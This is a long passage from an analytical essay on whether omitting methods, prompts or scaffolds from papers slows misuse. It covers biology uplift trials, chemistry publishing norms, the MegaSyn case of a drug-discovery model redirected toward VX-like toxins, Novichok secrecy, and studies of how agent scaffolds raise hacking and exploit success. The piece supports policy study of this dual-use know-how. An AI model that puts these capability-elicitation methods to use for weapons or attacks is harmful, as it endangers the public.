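Rummel's doubt points to a more general problem for anyone working from a paper. Even a complete description leaves out a good deal that its authors know, including tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice that written instructions do not convey, such as telling healthy cells from sick ones at a glance.

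The sociologist Harry Collins gave the classic example in *The TEA Set* (1974). He interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser developed at a Canadian laboratory. The design was in print and the scientists were experienced physicists, but none of those who relied only on written sources got a laser to work. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or a move between laboratories. Contact with a go-between who had only read about the laser was not enough. The builders often could not tell which features of their own machine mattered, so they could not have written them down even if they had wanted to.

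Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The Soviet Union had written procedures for producing anthrax, but it still had to bring in experienced workers when it moved production to a new plant. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difficulty to knowledge being held within teams, where secrecy and bad management keep it from spreading.

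Both works are evidence that publication helps an attacker less than it seems to. But neither separates a lack of tacit knowledge from other causes of failure, and a weapons programme can fail because of poor leadership alone. They also describe people who could learn only from documents and colleagues. A novice today can watch a technique on video repeatedly and ask an AI model why an experiment went wrong.

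### Can AI advice replace some of this skill?

AI models have clearly made the written part easier. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, a task that normally takes an expert several hours. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about 54% with AI. Even the low end of the interval would be a considerable effect.

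*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found that people from a range of non-expert backgrounds could match or exceed experts on biology problems that can be solved at a computer, when they worked with several models for up to 13 hours. The researchers concluded that more and more people could gain enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse.

But someone still has to be able to carry out a feasible protocol. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Half could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched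 off. Participants in both groups received only safety training. For each task, they received a goal and had to work out the procedure themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The tasks resembled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they produced was harmless. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

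AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. When the researchers pooled the results after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold gain. A larger share of the people with AI completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

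The trial and the protocol study are compatible because they measured different parts of the work. Models could readily give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they did worse at the DNA task, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials that a novice could not easily spot. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some manual skills better from a demonstration than from text.

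The researchers expected growing cells to be hard, since students usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it with no teacher and no AI. That result should worry anyone who relies on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Videos may teach skills that nobody can put into words, at least when a technique is common enough that many people have filmed it. An unusual step in a dangerous procedure is less likely to have a good tutorial.

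There is also some evidence that AI helps with laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates, and people who use a model more may also be more motivated. In the Massachusetts trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. The models in that trial are well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They add that the result may not hold once developers build scaffolds around the models or connect them to tools that automate laboratory work.

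### When a missing detail slows someone down

Withholding a detail from a biology paper delays people longest when they cannot get the material the paper describes. Anyone with the botulinum strain could easily determine the withheld sequence, but for a long time only Arnon's laboratory had the strain. Federal scientists could work out the sequence once they had the bacteria. If every hospital laboratory had been growing the same microbe, the redaction would have achieved very little.

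The time and resources each attempt takes also matter. Someone who lacks a detail has to try alternatives until one works, and in biology that can take days or weeks because cells have to grow between steps. Testing whether a flu virus spreads also requires live animals and strict containment. Participants in the Massachusetts trial were given the materials and could try each task as often as they liked, but eight weeks was still too short for nearly all of them. Someone who lacks a prompt can write another and see the result within minutes, which is one reason people have been able to rebuild software scaffolds.

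The need for unwritten skill has a more complicated effect, because it slows readers whether or not a paper omits anything. Omitting a detail adds to that delay if the detail would have told an inexperienced person which step to practise, or which of several possible mistakes had ruined the experiment. If the rest of the procedure is far beyond the reader, the omission makes no difference, which is why the NSABB was most concerned about findings that people could misuse with ordinary skills. As with code, omissions most slow the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who in biology are those without the materials, time or experience to find the missing step.

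## How chemistry has handled dangerous methods in print

Chemists were publishing ways to make poisons long before language models were connected to laboratory robots. Governments control dangerous substances, professional societies write codes of conduct, and authors mostly decide for themselves what to leave out. Chemistry has no close counterpart to the American board that recommended cutting the methods from the bird flu papers.

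Part of the reason is that chemical weapons don't multiply as viruses do. A tiny amount of a virus may be enough, but someone who wants a chemical weapon has to make the whole quantity, which takes precursors (the ingredients that react to form the final product), suitable equipment and a way to avoid being poisoned. Governments can watch for people buying these things. Much of the relevant chemistry was also in libraries before anyone thought of restricting it, so a review board for new papers would have come too late for the best-known weapons.

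### A treaty about substances and purposes

The main international law is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that it uses a "general-purpose criterion", under which any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The treaty therefore covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet.

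The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors may check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. The other two schedules cover chemicals that could be used as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses. Even a laboratory that makes Schedule 1 chemicals is exempt from declaration and inspection if it makes less than 100 grams a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

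The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to help anyone make a chemical weapon, but it sets no rules for scientific journals. Article XI commits members to the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. A government that wanted to censor a chemistry paper would have to reconcile doing so with this commitment, much as the American government had to consider the agreement on sharing flu samples. Censorship would also be difficult in practice, because whether a synthesis is legal depends largely on its purpose, and an editor can't tell from the manuscript who will repeat it or why.

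### Codes of conduct and journal rules

In 2015, experts from 24 countries met in The Hague at the invitation of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and drew common principles from existing codes of conduct. Under the resulting *Hague Ethical Guidelines*, chemists should protect materials and equipment from theft, teach others how chemistry can be misused, and promote the exchange of information for peaceful ends. The guidelines do not specify which details to omit from a paper.

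That vagueness is deliberate. The OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines Brochure* (2025) describes the guidelines as a foundation for other codes and not as "a one-size-fits-all rulebook", and adds that a code can support the treaty without mentioning chemical weapons. Chemists from several countries later based a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics on the guidelines, and the OPCW notes with approval that it keeps the same flexibility. A flexible code is easier for many countries to adopt, but it gives a chemist with a worrying result only general values, with no procedure to follow and no committee to consult.

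Chemistry journals mostly push authors towards completeness. The editors of *Organic Syntheses*, a collection of laboratory procedures, have every procedure repeated in a second laboratory before they print it. The American Chemical Society, one of the field's largest publishers, requires authors to point out significant hazards in the work they report. This rule protects readers who follow a paper's instructions to repeat an experiment. Editors at Nature Portfolio journals go further and may ask outside experts about a paper's security risks, but the editors still make the decision.

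The OPCW has long wanted closer contact with journals. At a 2005 workshop, it and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry concluded that journal editors should help spread the treaty's norms. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, still recommended "strategic partnerships" with leading publishers, which suggests that little had come of the idea.

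### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, made the best-known decision about what to leave out of a paper on AI and chemistry. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference about how drug-discovery software could be misused. The researchers had never considered the question, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, so they tried misusing such software to have something to present.

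Their software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules, guided by predictions of their properties. It normally penalises molecules that are likely to be toxic. The researchers made it reward them instead and aimed it at compounds resembling VX, a nerve agent so toxic that a few grains can kill. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates. They included VX itself, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, a large number of which the software predicted would be more toxic than VX. Fabio Urbina, who led the work, explained in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that it took some programming, open data and a 2015 Mac. He found it "a little surreal" how closely the process resembled the company's ordinary work.

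In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described what they changed, what sort of data they used and how long the run took. They also acknowledged that their MegaSyn software resembles open-source software that anyone can get. Their figure shows the generated molecules as points on a map, beside a chart of their predicted lethal doses. The only structure in the figure is VX, which is in any reference work. The researchers withheld the new structures and the operational details, and they did not make any of the molecules or work out how to make them.

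Omitting the list of possible poisons weakened the paper very little, because readers did not need it to understand the main claim that a company could redirect an ordinary drug-discovery tool quickly and cheaply. Withholding a prompt usually weakens a paper on an AI agent more, because the prompt may be part of the explanation for the result.

It is less clear that the omission protected anyone. Urbina and colleagues observed that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. A competent programmer could generate a new list by combining a public model with public toxicity data, so having the original would save at most the time this takes. In Bostrom's terms, the researchers withheld a data hazard but released an idea hazard, and they drew attention to it by publishing in a prominent journal. They did this deliberately to alert other drug designers who had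 given misuse as little thought as they had. They also suggested that developers control how people use such models by offering them through an online service, with code and data available on request.

Other scientists have questioned how dangerous the result was more than the decision to publish it. Margaret Kosal, who studies chemical weapons at Georgia Tech, argues in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that such software might help a sophisticated state programme, but that making a candidate molecule and handling it safely would still require considerable expertise and the right materials. This is difficult even with known agents, and harder with a substance whose properties nobody has studied. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computational drug design, draws a similar distinction. The experiment showed that the software was easy to redirect,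 but not that the molecules were toxic, since nobody tested them.

Both objections are sound, but they apply to the withheld list as much as to the published account. If most of the 40,000 structures were unproven guesses that few people could make, leaving them out prevented little harm. The list would have been most useful to a well-equipped chemist, who could also have generated another one. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) makes this point about states, which may be able to recreate restricted datasets and models. People without chemical training, whom the paper treats as a separate group, could have done nothing with the structures. Withholding the list is most likely to slow small, committed groups with some knowledge and equipment, and even they would have had to want a new poison when proven ones are in the literature.

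The experiment exposed a weakness in earlier official thinking. In 2013 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered whether the drug industry's enormous collections of data could help someone discover new weapons. *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (Mogl, 2013) concluded that they posed no greater risk than the much smaller collections that existed before the Convention took effect in 1997. The board reasoned that modern screening relies on tests outside the body, which may not reflect toxicity in a living animal. Urbina and colleagues did not have to rely on such tests, because they could use public data on doses that had killed animals. Chemists had published the individual datasets for good reasons, many of them to make drugs safer, but the datasets became more hazardous once software could learn from them together.

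### Drug sellers who read the journals

Leaving something out of a paper can limit misuse only if people who would misuse it read the paper. The chemist David Nichols learned that they do. In the 1990s his laboratory at Purdue University was using rats to study how drugs related to ecstasy act on the brain. One of the compounds, MTA, seemed to have ecstasy-like effects in rats. Other people read about it, made it and sold it as tablets. By 2002 six people had died after taking it, according to KUNC's *Chemist laments illicit drugmakers use of his discoveries* (2011).

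Nichols learned in 2010 that this had not been an isolated case. The Wall Street Journal had interviewed a European maker of "legal highs", new drugs that governments have not yet banned. Nichols told Laura Sanders of Science News that the man had openly described searching the scientific literature for ideas and finding Nichols's work particularly valuable. *Legal highs*, Nichols's January 2011 essay in *Nature*, describes the experience and explains that his laboratory never tested whether its compounds were safe for people, because it did not intend anyone to take them. The sellers were relying on a few results from rats.

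Nichols's papers were useful to drug sellers because they identified a few molecules, out of a vast number of possible ones, that affected the brain in a way customers might pay for. A trained chemist who knows the structure of a simple molecule can often work out how to make it. If Nichols had published the structures and effects but left out the laboratory methods, he might have delayed the sellers only a little. Researchers who withhold an agent's scaffold similarly leave out the method but still tell readers what works.

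The sellers are also a good example of Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", because they could make a compound but probably couldn't have done the animal research that showed which one to make. They also had advantages that a would-be poisoner lacks. The drugs were too new to be illegal, so a seller could openly order ingredients, hire a chemist and advertise to customers. People also buy such drugs in small doses, so the business did not need a large factory.

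Nobody knows how much of the trade began with academic papers. Andy Extance of Chemistry World counts over 560 originally legal drugs that have appeared since the mid-2000s, but this figure covers the whole market, including drugs designed by amateur chemists. Nichols's evidence consists of one compound linked to deaths and one businessman who was willing to talk. This is enough to show that some people who misuse research do read it, but not how many.

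### The nerve agents left off the list

Governments have sometimes kept chemical structures secret for much longer than any journal could. During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed a group of nerve agents now called Novichoks. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the schedules of the new Chemical Weapons Convention, and Schedule 1 did not mention them when the treaty opened for signature in 1993. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, the governments did not want to reveal how they had obtained the information, and they feared that publicising a new class of weapon would help it spread.

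Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme and became a whistleblower, included the structures in a memoir, *State Secrets*, and they became public in 2009. American officials still avoided the subject. *Australia Group* (2009), a confidential US State Department cable from March 2009 that later leaked, prepared diplomats for a meeting of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons materials. If the book came up, they were to report it, say that they were unfamiliar with the issue, and quietly discourage discussion by suggesting that it was "best left to experts in capitals".

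This may have kept some attention away from the book, but anyone could buy a copy. The treaty's own advisers were among those the silence hindered most. In 2013, about four years after the structures became public, Mogl reported that the Scientific Advisory Board had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of Novichoks. Inspectors use a reference library to identify chemicals in samples, and the board also worried that they might miss other poisons if the OPCW limited the library to the scheduled chemicals. The board recommended preparing for an attack in which the evidence pointed to poison but no listed chemical turned up.

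In March 2018 someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, with a Novichok in Salisbury, in southern England. The attack poisoned Skripal, his daughter and two police officers. The OPCW's director-general asked the advisory board to collect what the open literature contained on new nerve agents, and asked member states to share what they knew, only in May, after the attack. That summer Dawn Sturgess, a woman in a nearby town, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers over the attack on Skripal, and Russia has denied involvement.

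The members agreed in November 2019 to add two families of Novichoks and one further Novichok compound to Schedule 1, along with a separate class of nerve agents. The change, the first amendment to the schedules, took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 years after the Convention opened for signature. Until then, using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but states did not have to declare the specific agents and inspectors did not routinely check for them. Russia had announced that it would demolish the research centre where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules if it finished the demolition before the rules took effect.

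Some gaps remained after 2020. Costanzi and Koblentz noted that another family of Novichoks from Mirzayanov's book was still missing from the schedules, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* (2022) still describes international coverage of the agents and their precursors as uneven. Scientists also disagree about how toxic the agents are, because some computer studies do not support the very high figures in Mirzayanov's book. According to the OPCW's 2026 report, there is too little public information about all four new entries, which makes it harder to choose protective clothing and detectors for inspectors.

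The years of secrecy may still have done some good, since nobody knows whether earlier publication would have led another country or a terrorist group to try to make the agents. But few people seem to have used the memoir to make weapons. The two best-known attacks since it appeared are the one in Salisbury and the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. If Britain is right about Salisbury, the attackers there worked for a government that did not need the memoir. The structures alone may be of little use to others who lack the materials and a safe place to work, or such people may have preferred older, better-documented poisons.

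The history shows more clearly that secrecy held back defenders, who could have stocked reference data and tested equipment years earlier if governments had given them the structures in confidence. Governments that feared publicity could still have informed the OPCW's own scientists, just as Arnon could have shared the botulinum strain with federal laboratories. Once the book was out, continued silence protected much less than before and left inspectors no better prepared.

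### Precursors, equipment and remote laboratories

A recipe becomes dangerous when a capable group has the money and materials to follow it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make an effective biological weapon, but it did make the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. German chemists had discovered sarin in the 1930s. The cult used trained chemists, bought ingredients through front companies and built its own plant. Controls on chemicals are meant to catch such purchases, but in this case they failed.

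The OPCW's advisers worry that AI and automation could weaken those controls further. In January 2025 the organisation set up a working group of 15 experts, and later that year its director-general told the advisory board that AI remained a priority (OPCW, 2025). In its 2026 report, the group discusses software that plans syntheses and agents that can pursue a goal for long periods with little guidance. If connected to laboratories that accept experiments over the internet, such software could in principle let a customer design a complex molecule and have it made without handling the ingredients. Officials who watch only for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. The group also expects automation to reduce the need for tacit knowledge, although it says automated laboratories are still mostly confined to advanced research.

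None of the report's 16 recommendations is for authors to leave details out of papers. The working group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to those that give anyone access without a check. It also wants a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of requests. It considers measures for the companies, including verifying users' identities, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. This approach fits a treaty that provides for open scientific exchange. After its 2024 conference on AI in Morocco, the OPCW (2025) also stressed that the benefits of the technology should reach every region, which would be harder if scientists shared their methods only with a small group.

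These measures would apply at a different point from withholding a prompt. The Coscientist and ChemCrow papers left out code that would have helped a stranger direct a laboratory robot, but a stranger without a robot could not have used that code anyway. Someone with access to a robot and the necessary chemicals has already passed the barriers that chemistry mainly relies on, and may well be able to write the missing prompt. A remote laboratory that checks its customers and their orders can refuse a dangerous synthesis whether the request comes from a published agent, a rebuilt one or a person typing it in.

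## How much of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold

Withholding a scaffold can slow an attacker only if the agent works much worse without it. Researchers have mostly measured the difference on harmless tasks, such as repairing software or answering questions that need web research. The results vary greatly with the model, the task, and whether researchers measure successes or costs.

### A table of models against scaffolds

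Researchers can measure how an agent's performance changes when they swap its model or its scaffold, but it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the agent's ability. Breaking into a website, for example, requires both a model and a terminal, so removing either one removes the whole ability. The full experiment tests every model with every scaffold on the same tasks. Researchers can then compare scaffolds using the same model, and models using the same scaffold.

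If the contributions of the model and the scaffold added up, a better scaffold would raise every model's score by the same number of points. Statisticians call a departure from this pattern an interaction. With two models and two scaffolds, the interaction is the first model's gain from the better scaffold minus the second model's gain. When it is large, the gain measured with one model is a poor guide to the gain for another.

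Fang and colleagues tested ten models with the same scaffold. GPT-4 exploited 86.7% of the flaws within five attempts, and the other nine models exploited none. The choice of model clearly mattered, but a test with only one scaffold cannot show how much the scaffold added. Zhu and colleagues instead kept GPT-4 and removed parts of the scaffold, which cut the success rate sharply. Someone who read only one of these papers might give most of the credit to whichever part it varied, the model or the scaffold.

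*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that checked the answer. The third had the model write a complete plan before it used any tool. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder of two levels, which had 86 questions with three attempts at each. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

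| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

Opus scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, while GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. Opus was 20 points behind GPT-5.5 in the ReAct loop but ahead of it in the three-role scaffold.

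The 28-point gap falls to 14 if the runs affected by the fault count as failures. The ReAct loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than the division of work. Starace also left off the models' reasoning mode, which normally lets them work through a problem before answering. A scaffold with a planner may have supplied some of the reasoning the models would otherwise have done themselves.

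Because the two scaffolds with planners had identical tools, tools can't explain the differences in their scores. Switching from three roles to a plan written in advance raised Gemini's score by 11 points and lowered Haiku's by 26, so neither design was better for both models.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A scaffold may therefore matter most when a task is near the limit of what the model can do, which is where many dangerous tasks are likely to be.

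### Software and hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published two comparisons in December 2025. The software one compared the best outside scaffolds with a plain ReAct loop, using the strongest models of the day on SWE-bench, a public set of real programming problems. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

The 40% figure could mean 40 percentage points or a 40% gain on the lower score. A rise from 45% to 63%, for example, is a 40% gain but only 18 points. AISI writes "percentage points" when it discusses hacking tasks, so a relative gain is perhaps more likely here. Either way, the effect was considerable. Historically, even the newest model in the simple loop did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models.

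The gap between the two lines has since narrowed, and AISI suggests several possible reasons. Scaffolds may be losing their value as models improve, but the benchmark may also have too few hard problems left, or developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the newest models.

The comparison on hacking tasks gives a closer idea of what a withheld scaffold might contribute. AISI spent two weeks on elicitation, which means improving prompts, tools and settings to get the most out of a model. The team changed the agent's command-line tool, rewrote its instructions to cover known attack patterns, and altered its structure to suit longer tasks. The same model then scored nearly 10 percentage points higher than it had in AISI's previous best scaffold. AISI describes the test set in one place as the tasks used for tuning and in another as a separate set. If the team tested on the tuning tasks,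 some of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

The improved scaffold also saved money. It reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes and providers charge for, so someone without the better scaffold would pay about 7.7 times as much (1 ÷ 0.13) for the same success rate.

Whether that would stop anyone depends on the starting price. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. If the same ratio applied there, a $10 attempt would cost $77 with the poorer scaffold. The extra $67 per attempt would hardly matter to an attacker with one valuable target, but it would matter to someone attacking thousands.

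Extra spending can also make up for a worse scaffold more easily than before. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and a factor of 7.7 is almost three doublings. Older models gained less from larger budgets because they tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. To use such large budgets, AISI's agents needed a tool that condensed their history. That tool is part of a scaffold, but free coding agents already condense their history too. AISI also acknowledges that it cannot precisely separate the contributions of model and scaffold.

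### Elaborate scaffolds against minimal ones

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the extra engineering in commercial coding products produces a better agent. METR, a non-profit, estimates an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which proposes several actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest.

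Neither commercial product did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its score.

One explanation is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help when no user was present. METR also thought small changes to the prompts might moderately improve both products, so the result does not show that tuning is useless.

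Other comparisons from 2026 found moderate differences in success rates and large differences in token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. All but the largest difference in pass rates could have been due to chance.

*RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software upgrades, suggests that weaker models depend more on their scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.3% of the tasks in one public scaffold and 32.2% in another, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points. Most of the weaker models did better in OpenHands, which labels each tool input clearly and so makes tools easier to call correctly. But GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus did better in the other scaffold, where the model sends several commands at once.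 Part of a scaffold's value to a weaker model may just be that it takes commands in a format the model handles well.

Barbaste and colleagues suspect that success rises quickly with the first pieces of scaffolding and then levels off. They note that Mini-SWE-Agent, which has about 100 lines of code, reportedly solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. They present this pattern as a hypothesis because nobody has measured how success changes with scaffolding while keeping the model and tasks fixed.

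Average scores don't show whether agents solve the same problems. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best solved 147, but together they solved 184. Some of the 37 extra solutions may be due to chance, because running one scaffold five times would also solve more problems than running it once. Still, an attacker who needs only one success could gain from trying several public scaffolds, even if none is much better than the rest on average.

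These studies mostly compare general-purpose scaffolds, but the scaffolds that researchers withhold were usually built for a particular dangerous task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In earlier work by the same team, using a stronger model or more reasoning often improved results more than switching between versions of the scaffold. But all those versions contained control code designed for the puzzles. When the team tested that code separately, it still improved results, even with GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model. A specialised scaffold can therefore still help when general-purpose ones perform about equally well.

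### When chemistry tools help

In chemistry, the benefit of scaffolding depends on whether the task needs a tool. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built a 29-tool agent modelled on ChemCrow and tested it with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on specialised laboratory-style problems and exam questions.

The tools greatly improved GPT-4o's performance on the specialised problems. It correctly predicted the product of a reaction in 12% of cases alone and in 78% with the tools. When it had to suggest starting materials for a given molecule, its score rose from zero to 42%. Each figure is based on only 50 problems. Workable suggestions were also marked wrong if they differed from the reference answer, so GPT-4o alone could probably solve some of the starting-material problems despite scoring zero.

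ChemCrow is a useful second baseline because the case for withholding a scaffold depends on how it compares with other scaffolds. With GPT-4o, ChemCrow scored 72% on predicting products, nearly as high as the new agent, but only 8% on predicting starting materials. Yu and colleagues attribute its lower scores to its smaller set of tools and possibly less reliable code. On tasks like predicting starting materials, good tools can make a large difference even compared with an agent that already has some.

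Tools mostly made the agents worse at exam questions. GPT-4o's score fell from 80.5% to 71.0% on school and college questions and from 40.5% to 33.8% on graduate ones. Claude also scored lower on both, though it improved from 60.7% to 65.9% on college calculations. A chemist who examined the GPT-4o agent's mistakes found that over 90% of those on the school and college questions were reasoning errors, usually small slips partway through. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracted the model. Newer models may be less affected.

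Tools help with the specialised tasks, which include planning a synthesis, so they would help with a request for a dangerous substance. The ability comes largely from the tools themselves, many of which are neural networks trained for a single kind of prediction. Over 99% of the agent's mistakes on the specialised problems came from the tools, and the model had little trouble choosing the right tool. Someone who already has a good prediction program therefore loses little if a paper leaves out the prompt. Yu and colleagues published their code and toolkit.

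### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

The most public argument about models and scaffolds in 2026 was in software security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) described a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reversed the usual arrangement in papers on hazardous agents by giving only selected organisations access to the model while describing its scaffold in outline. The agent works in an isolated copy of the software, starts with the most promising files, makes many attempts in parallel and has a second pass filter the results.

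AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, argued that the system around the model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the code containing two of the flaws in Anthropic's announcement and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

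Fort said that these tests did not show small models finding and exploiting flaws on their own. The tests started from the point that a good scaffold would have reached after searching a large program. The objection is that reaching this point may be most of the work. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) adds that AISLE's prompts revealed the answer by describing how the flaws worked. Semgrep sells code scanners, so it too has a commercial interest in the argument.

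A reader of Fort's article gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times each on the repaired code and published the results on 9 April. Only one was right every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw in every run. A model that reports a flaw in any code would have passed the original test, so the eight correct answers were weaker evidence than they first seemed. In a real search of a program with 35,000 files, a model that flagged even a tenth of the sound ones would produce about 3,500 false alarms.

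Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole files and a plain request to find the vulnerability, and ran each model eight times on each of the two flaws. None found either flaw reliably. Most did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. This supports the critics, because it shows how much isolating the code had helped. It also supports AISLE to some extent, because a scaffold can narrow the search. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a model examines it.

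Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used a scaffold that narrowed the search without a person pointing to the flaw. The model first divided a file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each one. Vidoc also sells security software. Its results for the OpenBSD flaw, set beside Semgrep's, make a small table of models against scaffolds:

| Runs that identified the OpenBSD flaw | Whole file, plain prompt (Semgrep) | File divided into chunks (Vidoc Security) |
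|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

Opus seems to have succeeded only because of the chunks, which don't seem to have affected GPT-5.4's results. That would be a very large difference between the models, but the two companies scored answers differently and ran few trials. Vidoc may also have counted a less complete explanation as a success. Both models succeeded on the FreeBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs.

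### Tests on whole files

In *System Over Model*, Fort responded to the complaint about isolated code with a free scanner of about 1,700 lines. The scanner has a model summarise each file, look for flaws, and then review its own findings several times. It is not strictly an agent, because the model never chooses what to do next. Fort ran six models three times each on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. When given the repaired version, they correctly reported no such flaw in 17 of 18 runs.

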